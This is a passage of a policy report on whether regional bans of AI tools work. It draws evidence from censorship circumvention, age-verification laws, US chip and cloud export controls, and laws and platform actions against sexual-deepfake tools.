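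Free access alone did not lead the students to look for politically sensitive information. The researchers then gave some of them temporary incentives to read blocked news, and those students kept reading it after the incentives ended. *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary by the Stanford research centre SCCEI, reports that students newly exposed to uncensored news were 42% more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong and 64% more likely to consider studying abroad. They told other students little of what they learned. Chen and Yang conclude that China's censorship could survive even if many citizens had a way around it.

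Scientists used ChatGPT and students ignored foreign news behind the same national firewall. One likely reason for the difference is that ChatGPT solved a problem the scientists already had, while the students had never learned to value the blocked newspapers. If this is right, a government will find it easier to keep people away from a new AI tool than from one they already rely on. A ban on a tool for faking nude photographs might deter a teenager who has never tried one, provided that friends and advertisements don't encourage its use the way Chen and Yang's incentives encouraged students to read foreign news.

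### American age-verification laws

Since January 2023, American states have required pornography websites to check that visitors are adults. By January 2026, 25 states had such laws in force, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026). The Supreme Court upheld the Texas law in June 2025. Many sites, including Pornhub, one of the largest, blocked everyone in the affected states instead of checking ages (Ford, *Unintended Consequences of Age Verification Laws*, 2025). Other sites ignored the laws. If only some hosts obeyed an AI ban, users could similarly turn to those that ignored it.

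In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), Lang, Listyg and colleagues measured the change with Google search data. For each state with a law, they estimated what would have happened without it by using a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other states whose earlier searches had followed the same pattern. They registered their method in advance, which limits the temptation to pick the analysis with the most striking result. They report that, three months after the laws passed, searches had fallen by 51% for the largest site that complied and risen by 48% for the largest site that didn't.

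These percentages don't cancel out, because the two sites started from different numbers of searches. If the first had 100 searches and the second 60, the first would lose 51 and the second would gain only 29. Searches are also an imperfect measure of visits. People can type an address directly, and Google may count a VPN user's search towards another state, which would exaggerate the fall.

*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* avoids this problem by following individual people's browsing. The restrictions reduced the total time people spent on adult sites by about 10%. Of every 100 hours spent on the top sites beforehand, 50 were on sites that never restricted access. The other 50 were on sites that did:

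| What happened to the 50 affected hours | Hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Continued on the same sites through a VPN | 30 | 60% |
| Moved to sites that ignored the law | 10 | 20% |
| Stopped | 10 | 20% |

If VPN use and switching both count as leakage, 80% of the affected viewing leaked. That is far above typical estimates of carbon leakage, and it required no new factories or websites.

Total viewing fell only slightly because coverage was weak and the blocks were easy to get around. If every site had blocked access and the same 60% of viewing had continued through VPNs, total viewing would have fallen by as much as 40%. It would have fallen by less if some of the people who switched sites had bought a VPN instead. A government that brings more hosts under an AI ban can therefore expect a larger effect, but VPN use would still limit it.

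The displacement argument depends on people moving to less supervised services, and 10 of the 50 hours of viewing went to such services. Another 30 hours stayed on sites that obeyed the law, although the viewers now appeared to be in another state. An average over all viewers also can't show whether children, whom the laws were meant to protect, watched less.

### Casual and determined users

Casual users give up a tool when it becomes inconvenient, while determined users will spend time or money to keep it. How determined they are depends on how much they want the result, not on whether it is harmful. Chinese scientists who bought foreign phone numbers so they could use a blocked service to polish their English were determined, but their use was harmless. A teenager who fakes a photograph of a classmate because an app makes it easy is a casual user who does serious harm.

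Blocks mainly stop casual users, so a ban reduces harm most where much of the harm comes from impulse or convenience. Studies of average use cannot measure what share of the harm that is. Suppose 10,000 people use a service and 100 of them harm others with it. A block that stops 5,000 people halves total use, but harm doesn't fall if all 100 harmful users continue. A weaker block that stops 500 people cuts the number of harmful users by 60% if those 500 include 60 of them. A researcher who saw only the totals would think the first block was ten times as effective as the second.

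Professional criminals are probably among the determined users, since a VPN costs little compared with the proceeds of a successful fraud or extortion. One study comes closer to covering people with harmful aims. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) found that posts and users on forums for sexual deepfakes increased around the time of new restrictions. The increase seems to have begun before the restrictions, so they may not have caused it, but there is no sign that the restrictions drove members away. People who join such a forum have already made some effort, so they are probably more determined than someone who comes across an app in an advertisement.

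The Italian order and the American laws also targeted companies. Italians who used a VPN to reach ChatGPT did not risk a fine, nor do Texans who use one to watch Pornhub. A law that punishes users, such as the British offence of creating intimate images, might deter some people who would get around a block, but none of these studies tests that.

### Blocked services and downloaded models

All these studies concern services that need a connection every time someone uses them. A user of a blocked website has to keep a VPN working, and the company can look for VPN traffic and close suspicious accounts. OpenAI tightened its controls in July 2024 after detecting continued traffic from China. But a user of an open-weight model has to get past the block only once, to download the file, or not at all if a friend gives her a copy.

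A ban on weights may also give people more warning. Italians lost ChatGPT a day after the Garante announced its decision, while a law against a published model could take months to pass, and anyone interested could download the model in the meantime. The studies therefore probably overstate what a ban on open weights would achieve against determined users.

For casual users the error may be in the opposite direction. A VPN restores the same website within minutes, on the same laptop or phone. Running a model locally takes some technical skill, and a model small enough for an ordinary laptop is worse than the one the user has lost. Someone who used DeepSeek through its app is unlikely to rent the dozen data-centre chips its largest model needs, and more likely to try another chatbot or a foreign host that runs the same model.

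The age-verification laws are a closer comparison for open-weight models than the ChatGPT restrictions are. One company controlled ChatGPT, so getting around the restrictions meant deceiving it or paying someone else to do so. Dozens of hosts can offer the same open-weight model, just as many websites offer similar videos, and users can switch from a host that obeys the law to a foreign one that doesn't without hiding anything. The 20% of affected viewing that stopped is the nearest available figure for casual use of hosted open models, but it measures a habit that people find hard to give up. Businesses would probably comply far more often, as Italy's analysts seem to have done.

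National restrictions on DeepSeek could provide a direct test, because they removed an app while the weights stayed online. A proper test would track three things in the same country before and after the restriction: visits to DeepSeek's own service, requests to other hosts that run its models, and downloads of the weights. Hosts have the records for the last two. Surfshark, a VPN company, has used news searches, the developers' lists of supported countries and Apple's app stores to compile a list of countries where the main chatbots are officially unavailable, but the list doesn't show how many people there use them anyway.

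## Trade evidence: chip and cloud controls as a way to reach foreign developers

A government that can't forbid a company in Hangzhou to publish a model may still make the model harder to train. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips for months. Nobody can copy a chip the way they copy a model file, and most of the best ones come from one American company, Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* examined 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90% of them on Western hardware. In a text published by the Hudson Institute, Feith cites an estimate that Huawei will make only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

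If a chip control works, it delays the model for everyone, including attackers in third countries. Few governments have this option. Italy, for example, doesn't make anything that DeepSeek needs.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the controls covered shipping chips but not using them remotely. A Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's H100 chips could therefore rent thousands of them in Malaysia.

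### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule against such rentals on 16 November 2026. It took effect three days later, although the public can comment until 19 January, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). The rule's stated aim is to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The restrictions apply to Chinese companies whether or not they publish their weights.

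National Law Review (2026) gives the main test. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore

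12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

At 40% of their peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, 760 H100s could repeat the training of DeepSeek V3, the base of R1, in about four months. They would need ten years to train a model that takes 10^26 operations, the threshold in China's draft export rules. The limit would therefore obstruct the largest training runs but still allow developers to train models that were impressive two years ago. Data centres count together towards the limit if a network lets them share work.

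A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. More than 20 countries are on that list, including China. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, can't avoid the rule by renting through a Singapore subsidiary or an independent intermediary. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), suppliers also need a licence if someone else uses the chips to train or supply models for a restricted company.

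According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, the rule doesn't currently cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia. It also exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose the next video in an app. The exemption could matter for DayOne, which runs the two largest data centres in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and gets 69% of its revenue from one customer, probably ByteDance. The chips that recommend videos can also train language models, so BIS would have to check how they are being used.

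Under a separate rule, exporters need a licence to send any advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. The rule applies whatever the size of the data centre. Exporters are exempt if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and they report the sale. Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements on Foundries* (2026) notes that BIS has threatened import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

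Suppliers must also find out whether a data centre's customers have restricted owners, and keep records of the answers. If the data centre can't or won't say, the supplier has to resolve the doubt before shipping. A data centre that starts renting too much computing to a Chinese company after the sale needs its own licence. Centres that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to get one.

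That deadline hadn't arrived by early December, so it is too soon to measure the rule's effect. BIS (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department, which has to enforce the rule, will do so vigorously.

### Smuggled chips

The best evidence of smuggling comes from the courts. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced the case against the $160 million network mentioned earlier. Savov, in *US detains two for allegedly smuggling $160 mn Nvidia AI chips*, reports that the network's members allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "Sandkyan". The owner of a Houston company pleaded guilty. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that prosecutors have now charged 17 people in six investigations,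 though a charge is weaker evidence than a guilty plea.

The allegations against Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, are larger and less certain. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* describes allegations from an October 2025 investigation that Megaspeed helped move about $2 billion of Nvidia chips into China. Nvidia put the company on a "no sell" list in June 2025, but The New York Times reported that a Malaysian subsidiary received large shipments for another eight months. Nvidia argues that it had the Commerce Department's permission, and Megaspeed says it obeys all laws. The American government confirmed a criminal investigation in November 2026 but announced no charges.

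Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how much computing power was smuggled by the end of 2025. Indictments and press investigations point to the equivalent of nearly 300,000 H100 chips. With an allowance for undetected smuggling, the central estimate rises to 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. More than half of the central estimate is therefore an inference about undetected cases. At $30,000 a chip, the $160 million network accounts for less than 1% of the central estimate.

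### Computing rented abroad

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, has estimated how much computing power Chinese companies rent. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews) repeats its figures from the South China Morning Post, and *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh) gives the shares. The table compares them with the other estimates.

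| Estimate | Computing power in H100s | Share of China's total |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, smuggled by end of 2025 | 660,000 | about a third |
| Institute for Progress, rented in 2026 | 1 million | about a quarter |
| ChinaTalk, rented in large clusters, November 2026 | 1.2 million | about a third of computing suited to leading models |
| Institute for Progress, rented by end of 2027 | 2.8 million | about a third |

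The Institute for Progress made its 2027 forecast before the rule. All these figures come from models with uncertain inputs. In April, ChinaTalk estimated that more than a third of all Chinese computing was rented, and in November it estimated about a fifth. The April analysis, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, expresses confidence only that its national total is correct within a factor of ten.

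Renting was generally legal until the rule took effect, so these figures mostly measure a gap in the law. That gap may be easier to close than the smuggling routes, because inspectors can visit a few sites more easily than they can trace relabelled boxes. Epoch AI tracks foreign computing at sites with links to Chinese tenants, and ChinaTalk finds that about 94% of it is at three sites in Johor.

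### Traces of Blackwell chips in published weights

Published weights can also contain evidence about the hardware that produced them. Before training, a program fills the model with random numbers, dividing the work among a chip's processing units. The pattern of numbers depends on how many units the chip has, and training leaves some of the numbers almost unchanged. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, Nvidia's older Hopper chips have 132 units, while its newer Blackwell chips have 148 or 152.

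A group called UnemploymentLabs, led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, searched about 6 trillion combinations of chip layouts and starting values for ones that matched these numbers. Six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group released from April 2026 matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American companies can't export to China without a licence. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* reports that a real Blackwell chip reproduced 461 of the 469 rows of numbers tested in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, while an H100 could not. The method also correctly identified the hardware used for 24 models whose developers had disclosed it, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*.

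This is strong evidence about which chips produced the starting numbers, but weaker evidence about the rest of the training, which a company could have moved to other chips. Outsiders also haven't yet repeated all the tests on physical hardware. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) quotes the researchers' warning that the results don't show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law. If DeepSeek rented them in Malaysia, it probably did nothing illegal. The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release* reports that an unnamed American official told Reuters in February the chips were in Inner Mongolia. If so, they probably reached China illegally, but the official offered no public proof.

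### Two readings of the Chinese models

R1, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 all appeared while the chip controls were in force. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* concludes that the controls backfired, because the fear of losing access pushed Chinese companies to develop both strong open-weight models and their own chips. Hugging Face hosts those models, so it isn't a neutral observer, but it's hard to dispute that four years of controls failed to keep powerful Chinese models off the internet.

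80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* argues instead that Chinese developers are talented but keep up partly by using American chips that the controls failed to block. Without the controls, they might have trained stronger models or published the same ones earlier. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) also finds that the controls limit Chinese developers' computing power and force them to choose between better models now and less dependence on foreign chips later.

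The small gap between Chinese and American models does not refute this reading. American companies have about 16 times as much computing power for training, yet Chinese models trail by only about six and a half months. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports secondhand that an Institute for Progress analysis found a 16-fold advantage would normally mean a lead of about 13 months. By this account, distillation lets Chinese developers make up about half of that lead.

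A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each halving of China's computing would add a little over three months to the lag, or about half that after accounting for distillation. If China lost all the computing it rents, a third of what it uses for leading models, the lag would grow by about two months, or one month after accounting for distillation. This rough calculation, based on a single secondhand figure, suggests that a large loss of computing may delay its models' progress only briefly.

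ChinaTalk's estimate of the new rule's effect looks more impressive because it measures the delay in computing. For every 10% of China's rented computing that the rule stops, ChinaTalk estimates that the country would reach a given level of computing a little over a month later by the end of 2028. If the rule covers 90% of rentals, BIS refuses 80% of the applications, and 70% of the refusals hold, the rule stops about half of all rentals, which implies a delay of five or six months. ChinaTalk expects a shorter delay in the models' abilities, because Chinese companies can distil American models or steal their weights.

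### A comparison that could separate them

To choose between the two readings, researchers would need to know when these companies would have published their models without the controls. The closest substitute is to compare companies that lose access to computing power with similar companies that keep it, before and after the loss.

The November rule makes it possible to compare companies that depend on rented chips with companies that train in China. Suppose the renters' models trail the best American models by 6 months before February 2027 and by 9 months a year later, while the lag of the companies that train in China grows from 7 months to 8. The renters' lag grows by 3 months and the other group's by 1, so the rule's estimated effect is 2 months of added lag. If both lags grew by 1 month, the rule would appear to have had no effect on the models.

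Researchers would have to know who rents which chips, and companies rarely disclose this. They would also need to allow for renters switching to smuggled chips, companies in one group learning from models that the other group publishes, and changes in other American policies. Since January 2026, BIS has considered applications to sell China some chips, including the H200, a successor to the H100. Among the conditions in the Federal Register (2026) is that total shipments of a product to China stay below half of those to American users. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* argues that such sales add to China's total computing because Huawei can't meet domestic demand. If a company lost rented chips but bought others, the rule would look useless.

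The study of published weights also allows a comparison between companies whose latest models show traces of Blackwell and those whose models still match Hopper. Soha lists Alibaba, Tencent and Z.ai in the second group. Z.ai developed GLM-5.3, so a company may not need Blackwell to build a model that is good at hacking. But Z.ai might have done even better with newer chips, and it wasn't assigned to its group at random. A match with Hopper also doesn't show that Z.ai got its chips legally, because the method can't distinguish the H100 from the weakened Hopper chips made for China.

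### What chip controls cannot reach

A chip control affects only models that developers have not yet trained. Anyone who has downloaded Kimi K3 can keep using it even if controls restrict data centers in Johor, Malaysia.

Running a model also takes far less hardware than training one. UnemploymentLabs estimates that training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took thousands of Blackwell chips for two to three months, although it has little confidence in the exact number. Running the model takes only the dozen or so H200s mentioned earlier. That is less than 2% of the computing that the rule lets a Chinese company rent without a licence, so a group of hackers could rent enough and stay well below the threshold.

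Some dangerous models don't need American chips. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying it trained GLM-Image, an open image generator, entirely on domestic chips. Epoch AI thinks Chinese companies still rarely use domestic chips for the first and largest stage of training big models. This may change, since according to Singh, DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on Huawei chips in 2027. If it succeeds, the United States will have less influence over DeepSeek.

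Chip controls also don't distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones. BIS could in principle use licences more selectively, for example by requiring a company to test a model before publishing its weights. Such a condition would give a foreign developer a reason to change what it publishes, but the rule doesn't include one. ChinaTalk notes that BIS will judge data-centre applications case by case and hasn't said what it will consider.

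### Chips that verify their own use

The checks in the November rule depend on data centres telling the truth about their customers. Gomes wants some of that information to come from the chips, through designs such as FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees). The basic method is attestation, in which a protected part of the chip holds a secret key, records which software the chip is running, and signs the record. An inspector can check the signature without trusting the data centre's owner. Gomes also suggests limiting the amount of computing a chip does for jobs without such a record, and using location checks to detect smuggling.

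A smuggled chip could then block a large training job in Shanghai even if the buyer had forged all the paperwork. But the owner would have physical control of the chip, and a government with good laboratories could try to extract the key. Attestation also creates a record of what people do with their computers, and Gomes lists civil liberties among the problems to solve.

Chips already sold, which Gomes calls legacy hardware, are another problem. An Nvidia spokesperson told Bloomberg in December 2025 that millions of controlled chips were in use in businesses, homes and schools. Manufacturers can't add a protected processor to these chips, and an owner who wants to avoid inspection has good reason to keep the old ones.

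Growth in computing power would solve part of this problem. The Institute for Progress expected China's total computing power to rise from the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s to 8.8 million in about a year. If that rate continued and every new chip from now on could verify its use, existing chips would provide about half of the total computing power after one year and a quarter after two. They would gradually become too slow and too few to train the leading models. But China would have to require the same design in Huawei's chips, or companies could switch to those.

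For running published models, which takes so few chips, the old ones would remain useful much longer.

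## Case evidence: bans on tools for making sexual deepfakes

Open-weight models that can make sexual deepfakes have been public since August 2022 and run on home computers, so chip controls can do little about these images. Sexual deepfakes are a good test of a regional ban for that reason, and because the harm is well documented and several governments have outlawed the tools, the images or both.

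*Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026) reports that WIRED and the Indicator, a publication about online deception, counted press reports of sexual deepfakes at about 90 schools since 2023, involving more than 600 students. Most cases probably never reach the press. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) cites a survey in which 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. Deepfakes made by classmates are a local-use harm.

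When OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in 2022, it kept the model closed and filtered both requests and results. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence that it was used on a large scale to make sexual images of particular people. Four months after DALL-E 2's release, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion with a filter that users could easily disable, and altered versions became standard tools for making such images. But closed access alone doesn't prevent abuse, since Grok, the chatbot that caused the largest scandal of this kind, is also closed.

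### Whom each law binds

The European Union added its ban to Article 5 of the AI Act. Since 2 December 2026 it has been illegal to place on the market, put into service or use an AI system that creates or manipulates intimate material without consent, or child sexual abuse material (Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*). The part on intimate material covers realistic images of identifiable people (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Editing an existing picture doesn't count as manipulation if it neither exposes more of the body nor changes the nature of a sexual act (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

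Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains that the ban covers general-purpose providers as well as purpose-built "nudifier" apps. A developer therefore can't avoid it just by calling its product a photo editor. But the ban doesn't outlaw every model that could make a sexual deepfake, and ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* (2026) calls it a conditional ban.

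The ban binds developers and businesses, but not someone who makes an image for purely personal use, which the AI Act exempts. It is less clear whether the ban covers hosts, because Article 5 applies to AI systems, and a model file that nobody has built into a product may not be one. A host that also lets visitors run the model in their browser probably faces a greater legal risk.

British law is more explicit about files. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* made it a crime in England and Wales, from 29 June, to make, adapt, supply or offer a "thing" for generating fake intimate images. A "thing" includes programs, services and electronic information. The offence covers a tool if a reasonable person would consider it made or supplied for generating such images. The maximum sentence is three years. Developers have a defence if they can prove they took all reasonable steps to prevent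 use without consent.

A host isn't liable for a tool that a user uploads until it knows what the file is, but must then remove it promptly. The offence also covers British nationals and companies acting abroad, though this extension doesn't cover foreign developers working in other countries. In a February 2026 letter to Lord Davies, the ministers Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt wrote that the clause "bans nudification tools". However, merely possessing one is not an offence. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created a separate offence for users who create or request such images (Kingsley Napley, 2026).

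Section 72 of the same *Crime and Policing Act 2026* bans possession of tools that make child abuse images, but it had not come into force by late July 2026. Once it does, police will be able to charge someone for keeping a copied file, although they will first have to find it. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes a new power that could help with finding files. Border officers can require a traveller to unlock a device if they reasonably suspect that it contains child abuse material.

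The American Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, prohibits publishing intimate images without consent, whether real or computer-generated. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove reported images within 48 hours. In *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) read the act and 63 state laws and found that only five of the state laws explicitly target technology companies. Tennessee's law concerns what a tool was designed to do, while Arkansas's concerns what people used it for and whether the developer had reasonable safeguards. Minnesota has since prohibited websites and apps from letting users "nudify" pictures, but its law doesn't cover the underlying models.

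| Law | In force | Maker or supplier of the tool | Host of the model file | Person who makes the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban, Article 5 | 2 December 2026 | Bound | Unclear | Bound only in professional use |
| UK, intimate image tools | 29 June 2026 | Bound | Bound once it knows | Not bound |
| UK, child abuse image tools | Not yet in late July 2026 | Bound | Bound once it knows | Bound if they possess the tool |
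| UK, creating or requesting images | 6 February 2026 | Not bound | Not bound | Bound |
| US Take It Down Act | May 2025, platforms from May 2026 | Not bound | Not bound | Bound only if they publish |

British platforms have a similar 48-hour deadline and must also prevent people from uploading the same image again, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026).

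A British-style ban on possessing tools for making child abuse images might not survive in American courts. No federal law explicitly criminalises such tools, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026), and one district court has ruled that the constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-generated abuse images. The EU is still negotiating a directive that would make it a crime to possess or fine-tune a model designed to make them.

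### Counting models, visitors and images

Hawkins and colleagues studied Civitai, a website where people share image models and altered versions of them. Most of these versions are small add-on files, and many let a general model draw one particular person. The researchers collected data on all 34,439 models that uploaders tagged "Celebrity" between November 2022 and December 2024. People had downloaded these models about 14.9 million times.

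Some of the people depicted were hardly celebrities, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. In a second part of the study, the researchers hand-labelled 15,349 versions of two popular open models, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face. About 2,080 were designed to depict real people, and 96% of those depicted women.

The study can't show how many sexual images people made. The researchers did not run the models, and a download may lead to no images or to thousands. They inferred sexual intent from names, tags and descriptions. These are poor evidence because Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders reason to be discreet. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" but only 0.2% "nude".

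The study does show how quickly people can put a new open model to this use. Black Forest Labs published Flux in August 2024, and uploads of "Celebrity" models to Civitai jumped that month and reached almost 2,400 a month by December. In the hand-labelled sample, 29% of the Flux versions depicted real people, compared with 7% of the Stable Diffusion versions.

Most people who want a sexual deepfake don't need to download a model, because "nudify" websites and apps will make the deepfake for them. Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, tracked 34 providers and estimated that their websites had more than 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. Links advertising such services on Reddit and X had increased by over 2,000% that year. Visitors may leave without making anything, so the traffic is better evidence of interest than of harm.

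In 2025, analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse material, assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse. They identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos, up from 13 the year before, and placed 65% of them in the most severe category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos. These counts depend partly on where the analysts looked, but better searching is unlikely to explain a 265-fold increase in videos in a year when video generators were also improving rapidly.

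### Indonesia, Malaysia and Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking the chatbot Grok to undress women and girls in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. At its peak, it produced an estimated 6,700 such images an hour. Elon Musk's company xAI runs both X and Grok, so governments could press one owner to change both the tool and the platform that spread its images.

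| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 January | X limits Grok's image replies to paying subscribers |
| 10 January | Indonesia blocks Grok |
| 11 January | Malaysia blocks Grok |
| 14 January | X says that Grok's account will no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes |
| 23 January | Malaysia restores access |
| 1 February | Indonesia restores access on condition that X keeps to its promises |

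After the first change, journalists found that people who didn't pay could still make the images through Grok's website and app, as Ding and colleagues recount. The change on 14 January applied to paying subscribers too. X also said it would stop Grok from generating images of real people in underwear or similar clothing wherever the law forbade it. That gave other governments a reason to pass such a law, because X would then restrict the feature in their countries.

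Malaysia blocked Grok for 12 days and Indonesia for 22. Both governments lifted their blocks after X described new safeguards, but in early February Reuters reporters found that Grok still produced sexualised images in many of their private tests, even when they told it that the person shown had not agreed.

The January changes can't be credited to the blocks alone, because any of three other pressures could have persuaded xAI to make them. Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation of X on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced an investigation of xAI two days later. NBC News reported in April that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its App Store. Removal would have meant losing customers in every country.

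Whatever the cause, the restriction on editing photographs applied worldwide, so it also protected people in countries that had done nothing. In the carbon studies' terms, this pressure had negative leakage. xAI could change Grok for everyone because Grok is a closed model.

### Civitai and the copied files

Payment companies put more direct pressure on Civitai than governments did. In May 2025, Civitai announced a ban on all models designed to depict real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company cited payment processors and new legislation in the United States and Europe. The Take It Down Act had just become law, although it doesn't regulate model hosts. Despite the ban, Civitai lost its card payment service that month.

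Researchers at the University of Zurich found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models after the change. This is consistent with the earlier count by Hawkins and colleagues of 34,439 "Celebrity" models, which would have grown to about 46,000 by May if uploads had continued at the December 2024 rate.

Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it removed their models, and volunteers copied the models during that time. By July they had put more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, often under names that hid their purpose (404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*). Kamachee and colleagues also found a separate website that archives Civitai's models to evade moderation.

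Counted by files, roughly 10% of the banned models had reappeared on Hugging Face by then. The share of use that continued may have been higher, because volunteers had good reason to save the most popular models first. In the data Hawkins and colleagues collected, the top 100 models made up 0.3% of the total but nearly 10% of downloads. The share may also have been lower, because casual visitors who used to search for models by name on Civitai would have had more trouble finding disguised copies on another site. Neither measure includes copies on private computers.

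In July 2025 Civitai also blocked visitors from the United Kingdom. It said a company its size could not bear the cost and legal risk of complying with the Online Safety Act, which requires websites to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content and keep pornography away from children. The British government therefore made a foreign host leave without fining it. But British users could still reach Civitai through a VPN, and models already downloaded in Britain kept working. No study appears to have measured how many British users stopped making images of real people after the block.

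Pressure from the payment companies had a wider effect than the British law because it led Civitai to remove the models for visitors everywhere. In August 2025, 47 American state attorneys general asked Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and others to stop serving sellers of sexual deepfakes. A payment processor can cut off a company without proving a crime, even in a country whose courts would ignore a foreign fine, but it has no such power over volunteers who share files for free.

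Other suppliers can have the same effect. The largest forum for sexual deepfakes, with over 650,000 users, closed in May 2025 after an unnamed company withdrew an essential service and the forum lost its data. The forum had grown after Reddit banned a group with more than 90,000 subscribers in 2018 and many of them moved there.

### App stores and Hugging Face

In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women in photographs. The apps had 705 million downloads, many of them probably for other features, and had earned $117 million, part of which went to Google and Apple. After press coverage, both companies removed dozens of the apps.

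Removing apps that advertise nudity leaves many others that can produce it. Daffalla and colleagues tested 155 face-swapping apps with pictures of artificial people, and 70% had no technical safeguard against nude images. The share was 80% in Apple's store and 59% in Google's. None of the apps described itself as a nudification tool, so a reviewer who only read the descriptions would have missed them all. The researchers want lawmakers and app stores to require filters in any app that can make nude images. The EU ban may push developers to add filters if regulators apply it to general-purpose apps.

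Hugging Face has become a larger concern since Civitai's ban. In June 2026, AI Forensics, a European non-profit, tested the models behind Hugging Face's most prominent image-editing tools, and seven of the top nine produced a topless picture of an artificial woman. In *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics also reports that 73% of the requests it monitored were sexual and 6.7% targeted a minor. Only 3% of the tools it audited showed any sign of checking their output. The monitored requests show considerable demand for sexual images on Hugging Face, though they are not a random sample of activity there.

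Two days after the report appeared, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) wrote to Hugging Face to ask what it was doing to protect women and children. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found that the company had removed some or all of the content of most users identified in an earlier investigation, but had apparently left their accounts open. Closing accounts could reduce new uploads considerably, because some users upload many models. On Civitai, one user had uploaded 975 of the 34,439 "Celebrity" models.

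Hosts could also look for such tools themselves. In August AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically found tools on Hugging Face capable of making these images. A British court might ask why a host with access to such a method didn't use it, but under section 99 the host's duty begins only when it knows about a particular tool.

### What the bans have changed

The clearest change is that tools for making sexual deepfakes are harder to access. Grok no longer undresses people in public replies on X, Civitai no longer offers models of real people, and dozens of apps are no longer in the main app stores. All three changes came from companies that could lose customers, and only Grok's change followed a government block. People willing to look for an archived model can still find one.

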